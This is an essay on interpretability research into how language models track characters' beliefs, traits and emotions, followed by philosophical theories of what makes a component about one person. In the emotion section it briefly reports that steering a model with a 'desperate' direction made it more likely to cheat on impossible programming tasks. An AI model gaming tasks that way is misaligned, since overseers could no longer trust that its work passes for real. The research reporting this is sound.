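The binding lookback gets its pointer from "Bob" and "bottle" in the question. Its payload, "first state", then becomes the pointer for the answer lookback. The researchers suggest that models learn this indirect method because the story comes before the question, so it helps to attach an address that many later questions could use.

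### From coffee to beer

In the most revealing experiment, the model answers a question about what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, Carla comes second and the correct answer is "coffee". In the donor story, she comes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink, so the correct answer is "tea". The researchers copied the residual stream at the prompt's last token, a colon, from the donor run into the original run. The model's answer after the copy depends on what that stream contains.

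| What the copied stream contains | Answer in the original story |
|---|---|
| The drink itself: "tea" | tea |
| The names in the question: "Carla", "cup" | coffee |
| A reference: "first state" | beer |

When the researchers made the swap at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is the wrong answer to both prompts. Beer doesn't appear in the donor story, so the swap must have carried a reference that points to tea in the donor story and beer in the other, rather than the word itself. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because the answer lookback had already retrieved the word.

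Another test located the addresses. Its donor story had the same two sentences in reverse order, so "beer" came second. The researchers copied the stream at "beer" onto "beer" in the original, and likewise for "coffee". Each drink kept its own word but received the other position's references. Doing this between layers 33 and 38 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

The researchers also swapped the ordering IDs where they originate, at the characters and containers. This swap alone should not change the answer, because the address and the pointer are both copies of those IDs, so they change together and still match. It did not reliably change the answer. When the researchers also held the streams at the two drinks fixed, so that only the pointers changed, the model gave the other drink. This effect appeared between layers 20 and 34. General damage to the network would not explain why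 the answer changed only when the addresses stayed fixed.

### When Bob can see Carla

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his, Bob should now believe that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the visibility lookback. The model assigns a visibility ID to the sentence about who can see whom. One copy of the ID stays at that sentence as an address, and another goes to the later tokens as a pointer, which the model uses to fetch information about the character Bob observed.

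To test this, the researchers took stories in which the character could not see the other act, so the answer was "unknown", and copied in activations from stories in which the character could see the other act.

| Where they copied activations | Layers at which the character became aware |
|---|---|
| Visibility sentence only | 10 to 23 |
| Question and answer tokens only | after 31 |
| Both | 10 onwards |

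Between layers 24 and 31, neither swap worked alone. This gap makes sense if the model has to match two references, because swapping only one leaves an address from one story and a pointer from another. If the model instead copied the information from the visibility sentence to the question in one step, one swap should start working where the other stops.

The researchers are less certain what this lookback fetches. They blocked attention from the visibility sentence to earlier sentences and concluded that it probably fetches the observed character's ordering ID. They describe this as speculation because, with only two characters, "Carla" and "the other person" refer to the same character. If they are right, the model looks up what Carla did when it is asked about Bob, instead of writing a second copy of "coffee" into a record of Bob's beliefs.

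### Unrelated stories and larger casts

The same swaps had matching effects in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although the researchers replaced only whole streams in those models to save computing time. In stories with three characters, all three models could answer when no one saw anyone else, but none answered consistently when some characters could see others. The researchers therefore tested the mechanism only in the easier stories, using Qwen, and found the same two lookbacks.

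They also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story. They copied the last token's residual stream from a story where the right answer was the first option, "thrilling plot", into an unrelated story where the right answer was the second option, "almond milk". When they copied it between layers 33 and 51, the model answered "oat milk", the first option in the milk story. When they copied it after layer 59, the model answered "thrilling plot". The information copied at the earlier layers was therefore general enough to work in a story about different people and things.

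However, the subspaces that held these references in BigToM differed significantly from those in CausalToM, so an analyst who had located "first state" in the restaurant stories would have to search for it again in Noor's story. The researchers couldn't repeat all their tests on BigToM because its stories don't allow the necessary changes, and they call this evidence preliminary.

### Where is Bob?

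In these stories, the experiments found no permanent component for Bob. The model stores the drink at the word "beer", with an address that identifies its owner only as the first character. When someone asks what Bob believes, the model assembles the answer at the end of the prompt by matching a pointer from the question to that address.

Bob's name matters at first because the model has to connect "Bob" in the question with "Bob" in the story. When the story was about David and the question about Bob, the model answered "unknown". After the researchers copied in the activations from Bob's name in a story that included him, the model answered "beer". Once the model has found Bob's ordering ID, it no longer needs his name to find the drink.

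This could mislead an analyst who compares Bob only with Carla. If the analyst ablated the reference "first character" and left "second character" intact, the model would lose its answers about Bob and keep those about Carla, as if the analyst had found Bob's component. But in a story where Carla came first, the same ablation would remove the answers about her. The analyst therefore also has to test stories with the characters in reverse order.

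Position is less reliable when there are more people. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam" and then asked who loved what. With 20 pairs, position alone determined the answer near the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. The models also used the word in the question to look up the answer, and sometimes used a direct pointer to it. In one model, a formula combining all three methods matched the output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every pair as equally likely. These lists don't involve beliefs, but the results suggest that a model relies more on Bob's name when a story has many characters.

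The small transformer that Ehrlich and colleagues trained on two interacting automata kept a separate subspace for each. The same two automata appeared throughout its training, so a permanent subspace for each was useful. Tracking agents separately also takes fewer numbers. By the researchers' formulas, five agents with three hidden states each take 10 numbers if the network tracks them separately, and up to 242 if it tracks every combination. Almost every text a language model processes has different characters, which may be why it relies on labels that can apply to anyone. Researchers could test this by training a model on thousands of stories about the same Bob and Carla and checking whether each gets a separate subspace.

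### Anna's blue cup

Another limitation of CausalToM is that none of its characters is ever wrong. Nobody changes the contents of a container, so every answer is either what the container really holds or "unknown". The model could answer "beer" just by keeping track of who filled what. The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues describe also has no step that produces "unknown", so it explains how the model finds what Bob believes but not how it answers when he has no belief.

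In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) used texts in which belief and fact conflict, such as one where Anna believes the cup is blue but it is red. They found a subspace that controls which colour the model gives for Anna's belief. It controlled answers about the real colour almost as strongly, at 87% to 95% of its full effect, so it stores a colour without marking it as Anna's belief or as fact. A different subspace, at the end of the question, controls whether the model answers with the belief or the fact.

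To test that second subspace, the researchers copied it from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. In every case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed it was, not to the colour in the other sentence. Removing the subspace from ordinary runs of OLMo-2-7B lowered correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. If the text states Anna's belief outright, the colour goes directly into the shared store, without a lookback to what she saw. If the model has to infer her belief from what she saw, changing what she saw changes the answer 99% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B.

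A model uses some of the same parts for every character in a text. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that designs and runs its own experiments on other models. It studied questions such as where the 2026 World Cup final takes place (New Jersey) and where James mistakenly believes it takes place (Los Angeles). In the small model Pythia-1B, switching off one attention head lowered accuracy on questions about people's stated beliefs from 86% to 34%, while the model still answered 71% of factual questions correctly.

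The subspace that selects Anna's point of view may not be specific to people. A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), compared beliefs with other contexts in which a thing can have a different colour, such as a film, the past or an imagined situation. A subspace trained to control one kind of context also controlled the others, with 71% to 89% of the effect. These models appear to use much of the same mechanism for "Anna believes the cup is blue" and "in the movie, the cup is blue".

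## Telling two people apart in the same text

Prakash and colleagues found that Llama keeps Bob's beer and Carla's coffee apart by storing each drink at its own word, with an ordering ID that links it to its owner. This works as long as each token concerns only one person. But to compare the people in "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", a model needs information about both in one place. If the residual stream at "cool" holds Alice's height as well as Bob's coolness, the model needs a way to avoid treating Bob as tall. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) examines how a model does this.

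### Four classifiers and a router

The researchers gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Four sentences about each character implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. The researchers recorded the residual stream in layer 45 of 64 at the end of every sentence.

An ordinary probe looks for one direction per trait. It would do badly if "this person is patient" and "the previous person was patient" had different directions. The researchers therefore trained four linear classifiers together, along with a router for each character's place in the list. At every token, the router decides how much each classifier should count towards the prediction for its character:

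score for each trait = α₁·W₁h + α₂·W₂h + α₃·W₃h + α₄·W₄h.

Here h is the residual stream, each W is one classifier's weights, and the α values, which add up to 1, come from the router. At a full stop in Bob's description, the router for Bob's place has to find Bob's trait and the router for Alice's place has to find Alice's, both from the same h. The training did not specify how to divide the work among the classifiers.

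One classifier learned to identify the trait of the person the text was describing, and another learned to identify the trait of the person described before. Bogdan and Lindsey call these two ways of storing a trait "slots". Alice's trait is in the current-person slot while the text describes her, and in the previous-person slot when the text goes on to describe Bob.

| Number of classifiers | Traits identified correctly |
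|---|---|
| 1 | 29.7% |
| 2 | 47.0% |
| 3 | 54.2% |
| 4 | 56.3% |
| 5 | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 6.7%. The percentages look low because they include attempts to read a trait long after the character's description has ended. The probe with four classifiers was almost perfect for the current character and good for the previous one, but much worse for anyone further back, except the first character in the list. The large gain from a second classifier is good evidence that the model stores the same trait in two ways. Training a separate probe for every combination of character and sentence gave a similar pattern, so the router didn't create the pattern.

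The weights of the two main classifiers had a correlation of only 0.11, so they read nearly unrelated directions. The slots also differed in which traits had similar directions. The correlation between the two patterns of similarity was only 0.34, so the second slot isn't simply a copy of the first in another place. The same two slots appeared in a much smaller Qwen model and in Llama-3.3-70B.

An analyst could easily mislabel a component of this kind. A sparse autoencoder's feature for "the previous person was tall" would be most active in Bob's description, where nobody is tall, so the analyst might give it a label that describes Bob.

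### Who came after Alice, and is anyone tall?

The probe shows only that Alice's trait is available at Bob's words. To find out whether the model uses it there, Bogdan and Lindsey switched to lists of six people with one trait each. In one list, Alice (tall) came second, followed by Bob (cool), Carol (funny) and David (brave).

They first asked the model who came after Alice. The answer was Bob in the first list and David in a second list, where Alice and Carol had swapped places. The researchers copied the activations at "Bob is cool" and "David is brave" from the second list into the first. These sentences are the same in both lists, but different people come before them. After this change, the model became more likely to answer "David" and less likely to answer "Bob". It apparently answers this question by finding the sentence that carries the information "the previous person was Alice".

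They also asked whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. Patching wouldn't have been informative here, because activations from a list with a conflict might already include the model's conclusion that there is one. The researchers used steering instead. For each trait, they averaged the activations at the trait words that followed a person with that trait. At Bob's word "cool", they then added a small multiple of

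average after an uncool person − average after a tall person.

Adding this quantity to the previous-person slot made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to. This reversal is important because it suggests a more specific effect than steering the current-person slot, which raised the probability of "yes" in both directions and so seems to have caused general disruption. The previous-person steering worked only when the researchers applied it to the input of a layer's neurons. Changing what attention reads from the same tokens had no such effect, so the neurons at Bob's word probably make the comparison.

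The results were very different for questions about one person. In one experiment, nobody in the original list was tall, but Alice was tall in the list that supplied the activations. Copying the activations from Alice's own sentence made the model more likely to say that someone was tall. Copying those from Bob's sentence, which carried the information that the previous person was tall, had almost no effect. The researchers found the same contrast when they asked the model for the name of the tall character.

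| Question | Effect of changing the previous-person slot |
|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Changes the answer |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Changes the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Virtually none |
| What is the tall one called? | Virtually none |

The result for "Is anyone tall?" can't be explained by a backup taking over, as can happen in an ablation, because the researchers added information that was nowhere else in the list and the model still didn't use it. The same kind of information did affect its answers about conflicts, so whether a system uses a component can depend on the question. An analyst who tested the slot with only one of these questions would either dismiss it as an unused by-product or conclude that the model uses it, depending on which question they chose.

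Bogdan and Lindsey cautiously compare this to blindsight, a condition in which people respond to things they can't consciously see. They also report that steering the previous-person slot had no effect when the model had to recite the whole list.

### "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food"

If models can't easily retrieve facts about a person from another person's words, they should struggle when the grammar requires it. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this by giving a model sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." and asking what Bob prepares. The answer is drinks, but drinks are also what Alice consumes, so the model has to attach two relationships to the same word.

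Qwen3-32B scored barely above the 50% expected by chance. Larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.3-70B, also made regular mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models from their developers in the test, answered correctly most consistently. A score of 75% would not show that a model had solved the problem, because a model that stored only one of the two relationships at each object would get half the questions right and could guess about half of the rest.

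In one control, each relationship had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." Most models then scored close to 100%, so the vocabulary and the question weren't the problem. In the other control, the object came first, so each person's name came after it and could hold that person's relationship. Models did much better here too.

We don't know how the successful models manage the original sentences. They might combine a person and an action into a single direction, or use slots to mark which person goes with which action. They might also move one of the relationships to the next token, which would avoid the difficulty. All these tests required an immediate answer, but a model that can write out its reasoning first can restate the sentence as two simpler ones.

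### Whose anger, and on whose turn?

In a conversation, the current and previous speakers keep switching. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 keeps two speakers' emotions apart. They began with stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. Steering with these directions changed the model's behaviour. For example, steering with the "desperate" direction made it more likely to cheat on impossible programming tasks.

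The researchers then had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited person and a melancholy assistant. Random pairing matters because angry users usually get apologetic answers, so an analyst couldn't tell the user's anger from the assistant's regret in ordinary conversations. The researchers calculated four sets of directions, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn the activations came from.

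| | From the user's turns | From the assistant's turns |
|---|---|---|
| User's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two directions in the top row were nearly orthogonal, meaning they had almost nothing in common. They would have been similar if the model had a component for the user's emotions. The similar pairs were on the diagonals. The direction for "the present speaker is angry" was almost the same whether the user or the assistant was speaking, and the same was true of the direction for "the other speaker is angry".

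The researchers repeated the experiment with two generic characters in place of the user and the assistant. They presented these dialogues both as plain transcripts and as stories told by the assistant, and again found very similar directions. So neither direction is specific to the user or the assistant. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), a philosophical paper, calls these representations "relationally indexed" because they depend on a person's relation to the current turn, not on who the person is.

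The present-speaker and other-speaker directions for emotions are arranged in much the same way, so emotions that are close together in one set are also close together in the other. The traits in the character lists were arranged quite differently in the two slots. But the studies used different models, texts and methods, so this contrast may be weak evidence of a difference between emotions and traits themselves.

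Bogdan and Lindsey also tested conversations in which the user and assistant took turns describing characters, and the same two slots appeared. A further slot held characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described earlier. When the user and assistant described themselves instead, the model stored their traits just as it stored those of invented characters. The only difference between the speakers was that information from the user lasted slightly longer.

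A model could still mark which messages are its own. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) proposes a test for such a mark, which it calls a self-index. The researcher puts the same text into an assistant's message, a user's message and a system message (the developer's instructions), then compares the activations. If the model has a self-index, the activations for the user and system versions should be similar, and those for the assistant version should differ from both. A positive result would be compatible with both studies above, because a model could mark a passage as its own and still use the same direction for anger in everyone's passages.

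### Afraid, or talking to someone who is afraid

The other-speaker directions may encode more than the other speaker's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model while it answered "Hi, Claude." The model wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help when steered with the direction for a frightened present speaker. It told the user they were safe when steered with the direction for a frightened *other* speaker, and apologised when steered with the one for an angry other speaker.

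The directions show a similar pattern. Among the present-speaker emotions, sorry and guilty were closest to "the other speaker is angry", with cosine similarities of 0.36 and 0.34. The label "Bob is angry" would therefore be incomplete, because the direction also seems to represent how someone might react to Bob. This evidence is rough. Some of the steered replies made little sense, including one that welcomed the user to a luxury car dealership. Also, although the emotions were paired at random, the model that wrote the dialogues may have portrayed them more convincingly when they suited each other, which would link anger to guilt in the data.

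Even during a user's own turn, an active emotion direction may not represent what the user feels. In one test, the user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. The researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000. With the higher dose, the direction for "terrified" became more active in the later layers, although the user was equally cheerful in both versions. The model was apparently representing the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

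### Looking for a mood that lasts

A person who gets bad news in the morning may still be sad while discussing the weather at lunch. If a model had a lasting record of Bob's mood, that record would be a good candidate for part of its model of Bob. The emotion directions don't provide such a record, since they follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current words.

The model can recover a person's emotion, though. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which one person felt one emotion and a second person felt another, then a sentence mentioned both again. When the text returned to the first person, even with only a word like "her", the direction for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the direction for the second person's emotion stayed low. So the model had kept track of who felt what, although neither emotion had remained active throughout.

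The researchers then searched directly for a direction that would show a character's emotion at every token. They collected dialogues that each began with a description of how a character felt. The character then expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. A single probe had to use the character's own words to identify which of 15 emotions the character felt.

| What the character does | Probe accuracy |
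|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind another emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story about people with another emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

These results were above the 6.7% expected by chance, but the researchers concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the invented dialogues. When they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content, and even their scores were very low.

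The table gives some reason to suspect this. In four of the five conditions, a language model wrote the character's words after being told what the character felt, so it could have left clues in the wording. For the neutral topics, the researchers only added a description of the character's feelings to the start of emotionally neutral dialogues. The dialogue's wording therefore couldn't reveal the emotion, and accuracy fell by about half. It was still well above chance, so some information from the description did reach the later tokens.

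The check on ordinary documents is also imperfect, because even a good direction can be most active in misleading places. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, extracted directions for the same 171 emotions from Google's Gemma-2-27b and found much the same main axis, from unpleasant to pleasant. Yet at least 52% of the directions were most active at tokens that don't express a concept. When a document contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, also found this axis in two smaller open models. Strange top examples are therefore weak evidence against a probe. In the search for a lasting mood, however, whole passages lacked emotional content, which is stronger evidence than an odd top token.

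Sofroniew and colleagues don't rule out a lasting state, which could take a form that a linear probe can't detect. Or the model could leave the emotion stored at the earlier tokens and retrieve it through attention when needed, which would fit what happened when people were mentioned again. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* supports the second possibility with texts in which things change several times. The models it tested collected the relevant information at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating a record as they processed the text.

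### A janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog

The speaker may also be a character the model is playing. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders to compare three situations in Google's Gemma-3-4B: the model answering as its usual assistant, answering as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and writing a story about other characters.

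The personas kept many of the assistant's features. Features for its habits, such as offering help, were active on average in 82% of the assistant's samples and 57% of the personas', but almost never in stories. One feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and every persona, including the dog. As a control, the researchers steered the model with 150 random directions, and none brought out the assistant's behaviour. They confirmed the main findings in Llama-3.1-8B.

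They interpret these features as a core of the assistant that survives inside each persona. But Poppy and the assistant were both replying to an emotional user, while the characters in the stories had no user to comfort. The validating feature may therefore belong to whoever answers the user, which would make it another component for a role. One test would be to have Poppy talk only to another dog, with no user to help, and see whether the feature is still active.

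The features that distinguished the personas were also fairly general. The teacher had features for teaching and friendliness, and Poppy had features for dogs and a childlike tone. Another friendly teacher would probably activate most of the teacher's features.

### The monitor beside the bed

A component for "the present speaker is angry" works like the heart monitor beside a hospital bed, which shows the pulse of whoever is in the bed. It shows Bob's pulse while he is there, and Carol's when she takes his place. To learn Bob's pulse, a nurse needs the reading and has to know who is in the bed.

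As with the reference "first character", a comparison with Carol can fail to show that a direction represents the present speaker's emotion rather than Bob's. If only Bob is angry, ablating the direction for the present speaker's anger affects only him, so the direction looks specific to Bob. The analyst therefore also has to swap the two people's emotions. Similarly, a probe that seems to read a chatbot's model of its user may be reading its model of whoever is speaking.

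An analyst can follow Bob through the conversation by using the present-speaker direction on his turns and the other-speaker direction on Carol's. The same two directions would work equally well for following Carol. The model's handling of Bob is specific to him in the connection that brings back his emotion, rather than hers, when the text mentions him again. Sofroniew and colleagues observed that this happens but didn't trace the connection. An analyst could look for it by patching activations at Bob's name between two conversations in which he has different emotions, then checking which emotion returns at the next "he".

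It is also unclear which role the other-speaker direction represents, because the dialogues had only two speakers. With two people, the other speaker is also the last person who spoke and the person the reply is for. A third speaker would separate these roles. For example, if Bob says something angry, Carol says something sad, and Dave then replies to Bob, the last person who spoke before Dave is Carol, but the reply is for Bob.

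| If the direction represents | On Dave's turn it should show |
|---|---|
| Whoever spoke last | Carol's sadness |
| Whoever Dave is answering | Bob's anger |
| Everyone except Dave | Some of both |

The previous-person slot supports the first answer because it depends on the order in which people appear. But steering the model with the direction for a frightened other speaker made it reassure the person it was talking to, which supports the second answer.

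## What makes a component about this person and not another

An analyst can show that a component responds to Bob's name and that the system can't answer questions about Bob without it, but this doesn't show whom the component is about. The kitchen learner's memory could be about its partner or about anyone with the same speeds. The Obama neuron could be about the man or the word. Llama's "first character" reference is about whoever comes first in the story. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a thought or a name about one thing and not another, and their main answers differ on what components like these are about.

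### Two plumbers called Bob Reed

Suppose a letting agency regularly retrains a chatbot on its correspondence. The agency has always used the same plumber, Bob Reed, who is 61. Leeds has another plumber called Bob Reed, who is 34, and the agency has never dealt with him. An analyst finds a component that activates on the older Bob's messages. Ablating it ruins the chatbot's answers about him but not those about Carol. To find out what the component contains, the analyst patches it into a prompt about an unnamed man and asks the chatbot questions about him.

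| | The component's answer | Older Bob | Younger Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job | plumber | plumber | plumber |
| City | Leeds | Leeds | Leeds |
| Age | thirties | 61 | 34 |
| Pet | dog | cat | dog |
| Works weekends | yes | no | yes |

The older Bob writes in slang, once looked after his sister's dog, and once came out on a Saturday for a burst pipe. The chatbot drew wrong conclusions about him from these facts, and those conclusions happen to describe the younger Bob perfectly.

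### Whoever the description fits

Perhaps a component is about whoever its contents describe best. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains why descriptions identify a person better than resemblance does. A picture of Mahatma Gandhi resembles everyone who looks like him, but the description "the Indian nationalist leader assassinated on 30 January 1948" probably fits only one person. This view also explains how a thinker can answer questions about someone and predict what they will do, since the description supplies the answers.

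Few of the components in the earlier cases contain a description precise enough to fit only one person. By this standard, a chatbot's demographic settings are about a type of person.

A more detailed description can pick out the wrong person. The component in the agency's chatbot gets five out of five facts right about the younger Bob and two out of five about the older one, so if we go by best fit, it is a model of the younger Bob. The chatbot would then have an accurate model of someone it has never encountered, but none of the older Bob, whom it writes to every week.

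*On Causal Theories of Proper Names* (Yang, 2017) discusses a similar case that the philosopher Saul Kripke used against best fit. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt found the proof and Gödel stole it. If best fit were right, these people would be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought they would plainly be talking about Gödel and would be wrong about him.

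A defender of best fit can add the source of the information to the description. The philosopher John Searle suggested that someone's concept of water might include "the stuff causing my current experiences" of a clear, drinkable liquid. Similarly, the component's description might include "the man who sends these messages", which fits only the older Bob. But an analyst would have to find that part of the description inside the network, for example as a connection to the sender's address. A defender who adds the source also concedes that the origin of the information matters.

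### Whoever the information came from

Around 1970, Kripke and Keith Donnellan proposed that a name refers to whoever stands at the start of a chain of uses. *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives the example of a family dog whose owners named it Randy and passed the name on to other people. If a typing error made the dog famous as "Candy", people who used that name would still be talking about Randy, whatever they believed about the dog, because their use leads back to the same naming.

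On the causal theory, the agency's component is about the older Bob, because all its information came from him, and it is wrong about his age, pet and weekends. This fits well with Armstrong's idea that Alice could have a very bad model of Bob.

Kripke required each person in the chain to intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark starts a new chain. Nothing in the component obviously corresponds to such an intention. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes the reply that people fixed what the names refer to before the model was trained, and that the model inherits those references from their texts.

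The causal theory also has to explain how a name can come to refer to something else by accident. Gareth Evans raised this objection with the name "Madagascar". In Michaelson's simplified version, the name originally referred to part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo misunderstood it and passed it on as the name of an island. It now refers to the island, even though everyone tried to use the name as they had heard it.

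Evans concluded that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. *Historical–causal theories* (Devitt, 1998) similarly emphasises that a name is usually attached to its bearer through many encounters, not only the first naming. Suppose the younger Bob takes over the agency's work and nobody notices. After a thousand messages from the older Bob and ten from the younger, the component is still about the older Bob but contains a few errors. After several thousand more from the younger Bob, it is presumably about him, though in between it may not be clearly about either.

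Michaelson argues that whether misusing a name is a mistake or the start of a new name can depend on what people do afterwards. If the same is true of components, the younger Bob's first message might count as contaminating an old model or as beginning a new one, depending on who writes to the agency next year. An analyst examining the network on the day of that message could not tell which.

Yang raises a further difficulty for Evans, known as the qua problem. Suppose each message came from a particular man, who is a plumber in his sixties, through an email account. The information comes from the man, from a plumber, from a man in his sixties and from the account, so its source alone doesn't determine whether the component is about an individual, a type or an account.

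### Two identical networks

If the younger Bob happened to send a second agency exactly the messages that the older Bob sent the first, and everything else about the training were the same, the two agencies would end up with identical networks. According to the causal theory, the same component would be about the older Bob in the first network and the younger Bob in the second. No test of the networks could reveal the difference, just as none could when Carol types exactly what Bob typed.

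Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical from water. People on the two planets would describe their "water" in the same words but be thinking about different substances. Similarly, a photograph of one identical twin is of that twin and not the other, even if nothing in it shows which twin it is.

If the causal theory is right, an analyst can't always tell whom a component is about by examining the network, and may also need records of its training. The best-fit theory avoids this problem, because two identical components have the same contents and so are about the same person. But that person is the younger Bob, even for the agency that has only dealt with the older Bob.

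### Whoever it was shaped to track

A simpler causal theory ignores history and holds that a component represents whatever makes it active. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains why this theory has trouble accounting for mistakes. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If her thought represents whatever causes it, then it represents "a cat or a small fox", and she has made no mistake. The same problem arises for the unit that responded to both the Sydney Opera House and a temple the patient had mistaken for it. On the simpler theory, the unit represents "the Opera House or the temple", so its response to the temple was correct.

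The philosopher Fred Dretske started from a strict kind of information he called indication. A state indicates that Bob is present only if Bob is present and, under the relevant background conditions, the state guarantees it. Indication can therefore never be false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that a theory equating representation with indication would rule out misrepresentation. Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A damaged organ still has its function even when it can't perform it, and a representation can likewise fail to perform its function.

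Functions come from selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so helped animals survive, and Dretske thought that learning could also give a state a function. Training selects components in a network by strengthening those that improve the output. If the agency's component became strong because it helped the chatbot deal with the older Bob, then its function is to track him. It is therefore an error for the component to become active when the younger Bob writes in.

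Ruth Millikan focuses on the parts of a system that use a representation. *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates her approach with monkeys' alarm calls. The content of a call depends on the circumstances in which the listeners' response would help them survive. In the chatbot, later layers correspond to the listeners. They use the component to select which jobs to offer and how to word the message, and during training those choices turned out well when the recipient was the older Bob.

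A thoroughly wrong model is harder for this theory to explain than for the causal one, because training would not strengthen a component that never helped. Alice's word map gets worse with every round, so it can't have acquired the function of tracking Bob through success. But in Millikan's theory, a new item can also get its function from the mechanism that produced it. If Alice has a learning routine whose function is to build models of the people she meets, then the map it builds from Bob's clues has the function of modelling him, even if it models him badly.

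The theory also gives a clear reason to call some components models of a type. In the cooking game, training rewarded the learner for using its partner's speeds, and partners with the same speeds were interchangeable. The function of the learner's memory was therefore to track speeds, not individuals.

It is less clear whom the agency's component is about. Only one Bob Reed wrote to the agency during training, so tracking him and tracking "whoever signs as Bob Reed" would have brought the same reward. If the component tracks whoever signs as Bob Reed, its response to the younger Bob is correct.

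A function can also change. Penguins' flippers evolved from limbs once used for flight but no longer have that function, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines function. By that standard, enough retraining on the younger Bob's messages would make tracking him the component's function, which agrees with Evans.

### Spider-Man and other people who don't exist

Spider-Man is fictional, so CLIP's Spider-Man neuron isn't about a real person. A component for a fictional plumber called Bob Reed is a harder case, because a real Bob Reed might match the description. If a component is about whoever best fits its description, this one would then be about the real Bob Reed, and perhaps the novel it came from would be too, even though the novelist had never heard of him.

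The causal theory avoids this coincidence because the information traces back to an author's invention, not to a plumber in Leeds. But it leaves open what the component is about instead. Michaelson discusses a related case, the name "Madagascar". After Polo's mistake, mapmakers used the name for an island for about two hundred years before any European had seen the island that now bears it. One could say the name referred to nothing during that time, though Michaelson prefers to think that the present name began only when a sailor reached the island.

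An account based on a component's function handles fictional characters best. A component can have the function of tracking a character through a text, and it can do this well or badly. If it leads a model to name the wrong alter ego for Spider-Man, the model has made an error, even though no such person exists.

| Case | Best fit | Causal origin | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's badly wrong model | Younger Bob | Older Bob | Older Bob, if it helped with him during training |
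| The younger Bob writes in and activates it | Correct | Mistaken identity | Mistaken, unless its function is to track anyone with that name |
| A fictional Bob | Nobody, or a real man who happens to fit | No real person | A character, if it helped to track one |

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes the question of why a state represents anything at all from the question of why it represents one thing in particular. Function is more helpful with the first question. It explains why a record of how Bob thinks is a model of him, while a trace that his messages happen to leave in the network is not. Causal origin seems the best guide to the second question when the person is real. Best fit is useful as evidence, because a description that came from someone usually fits them, but the agency's component shows that the person a description came from is not always the person it fits best.

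### Harding's criteria

These theories concern minds and language in general, but some philosophers have proposed criteria specifically for neural networks. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) gives three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

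Harding tests for information with a probe. A successful probe shows that the activations and the property have enough mutual information, the measure Armstrong suggested for symbols. Suppose the property is which of two Bob Reeds wrote a message. If both write equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty. A component that identifies the right man nine times in ten, equally well for each, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. But in the agency's real correspondence every message comes from the older Bob, so there is no uncertainty to remove and the component carries no information about which Bob it is, whatever else it contains. To use this test, an analyst has to include messages from the younger Bob.

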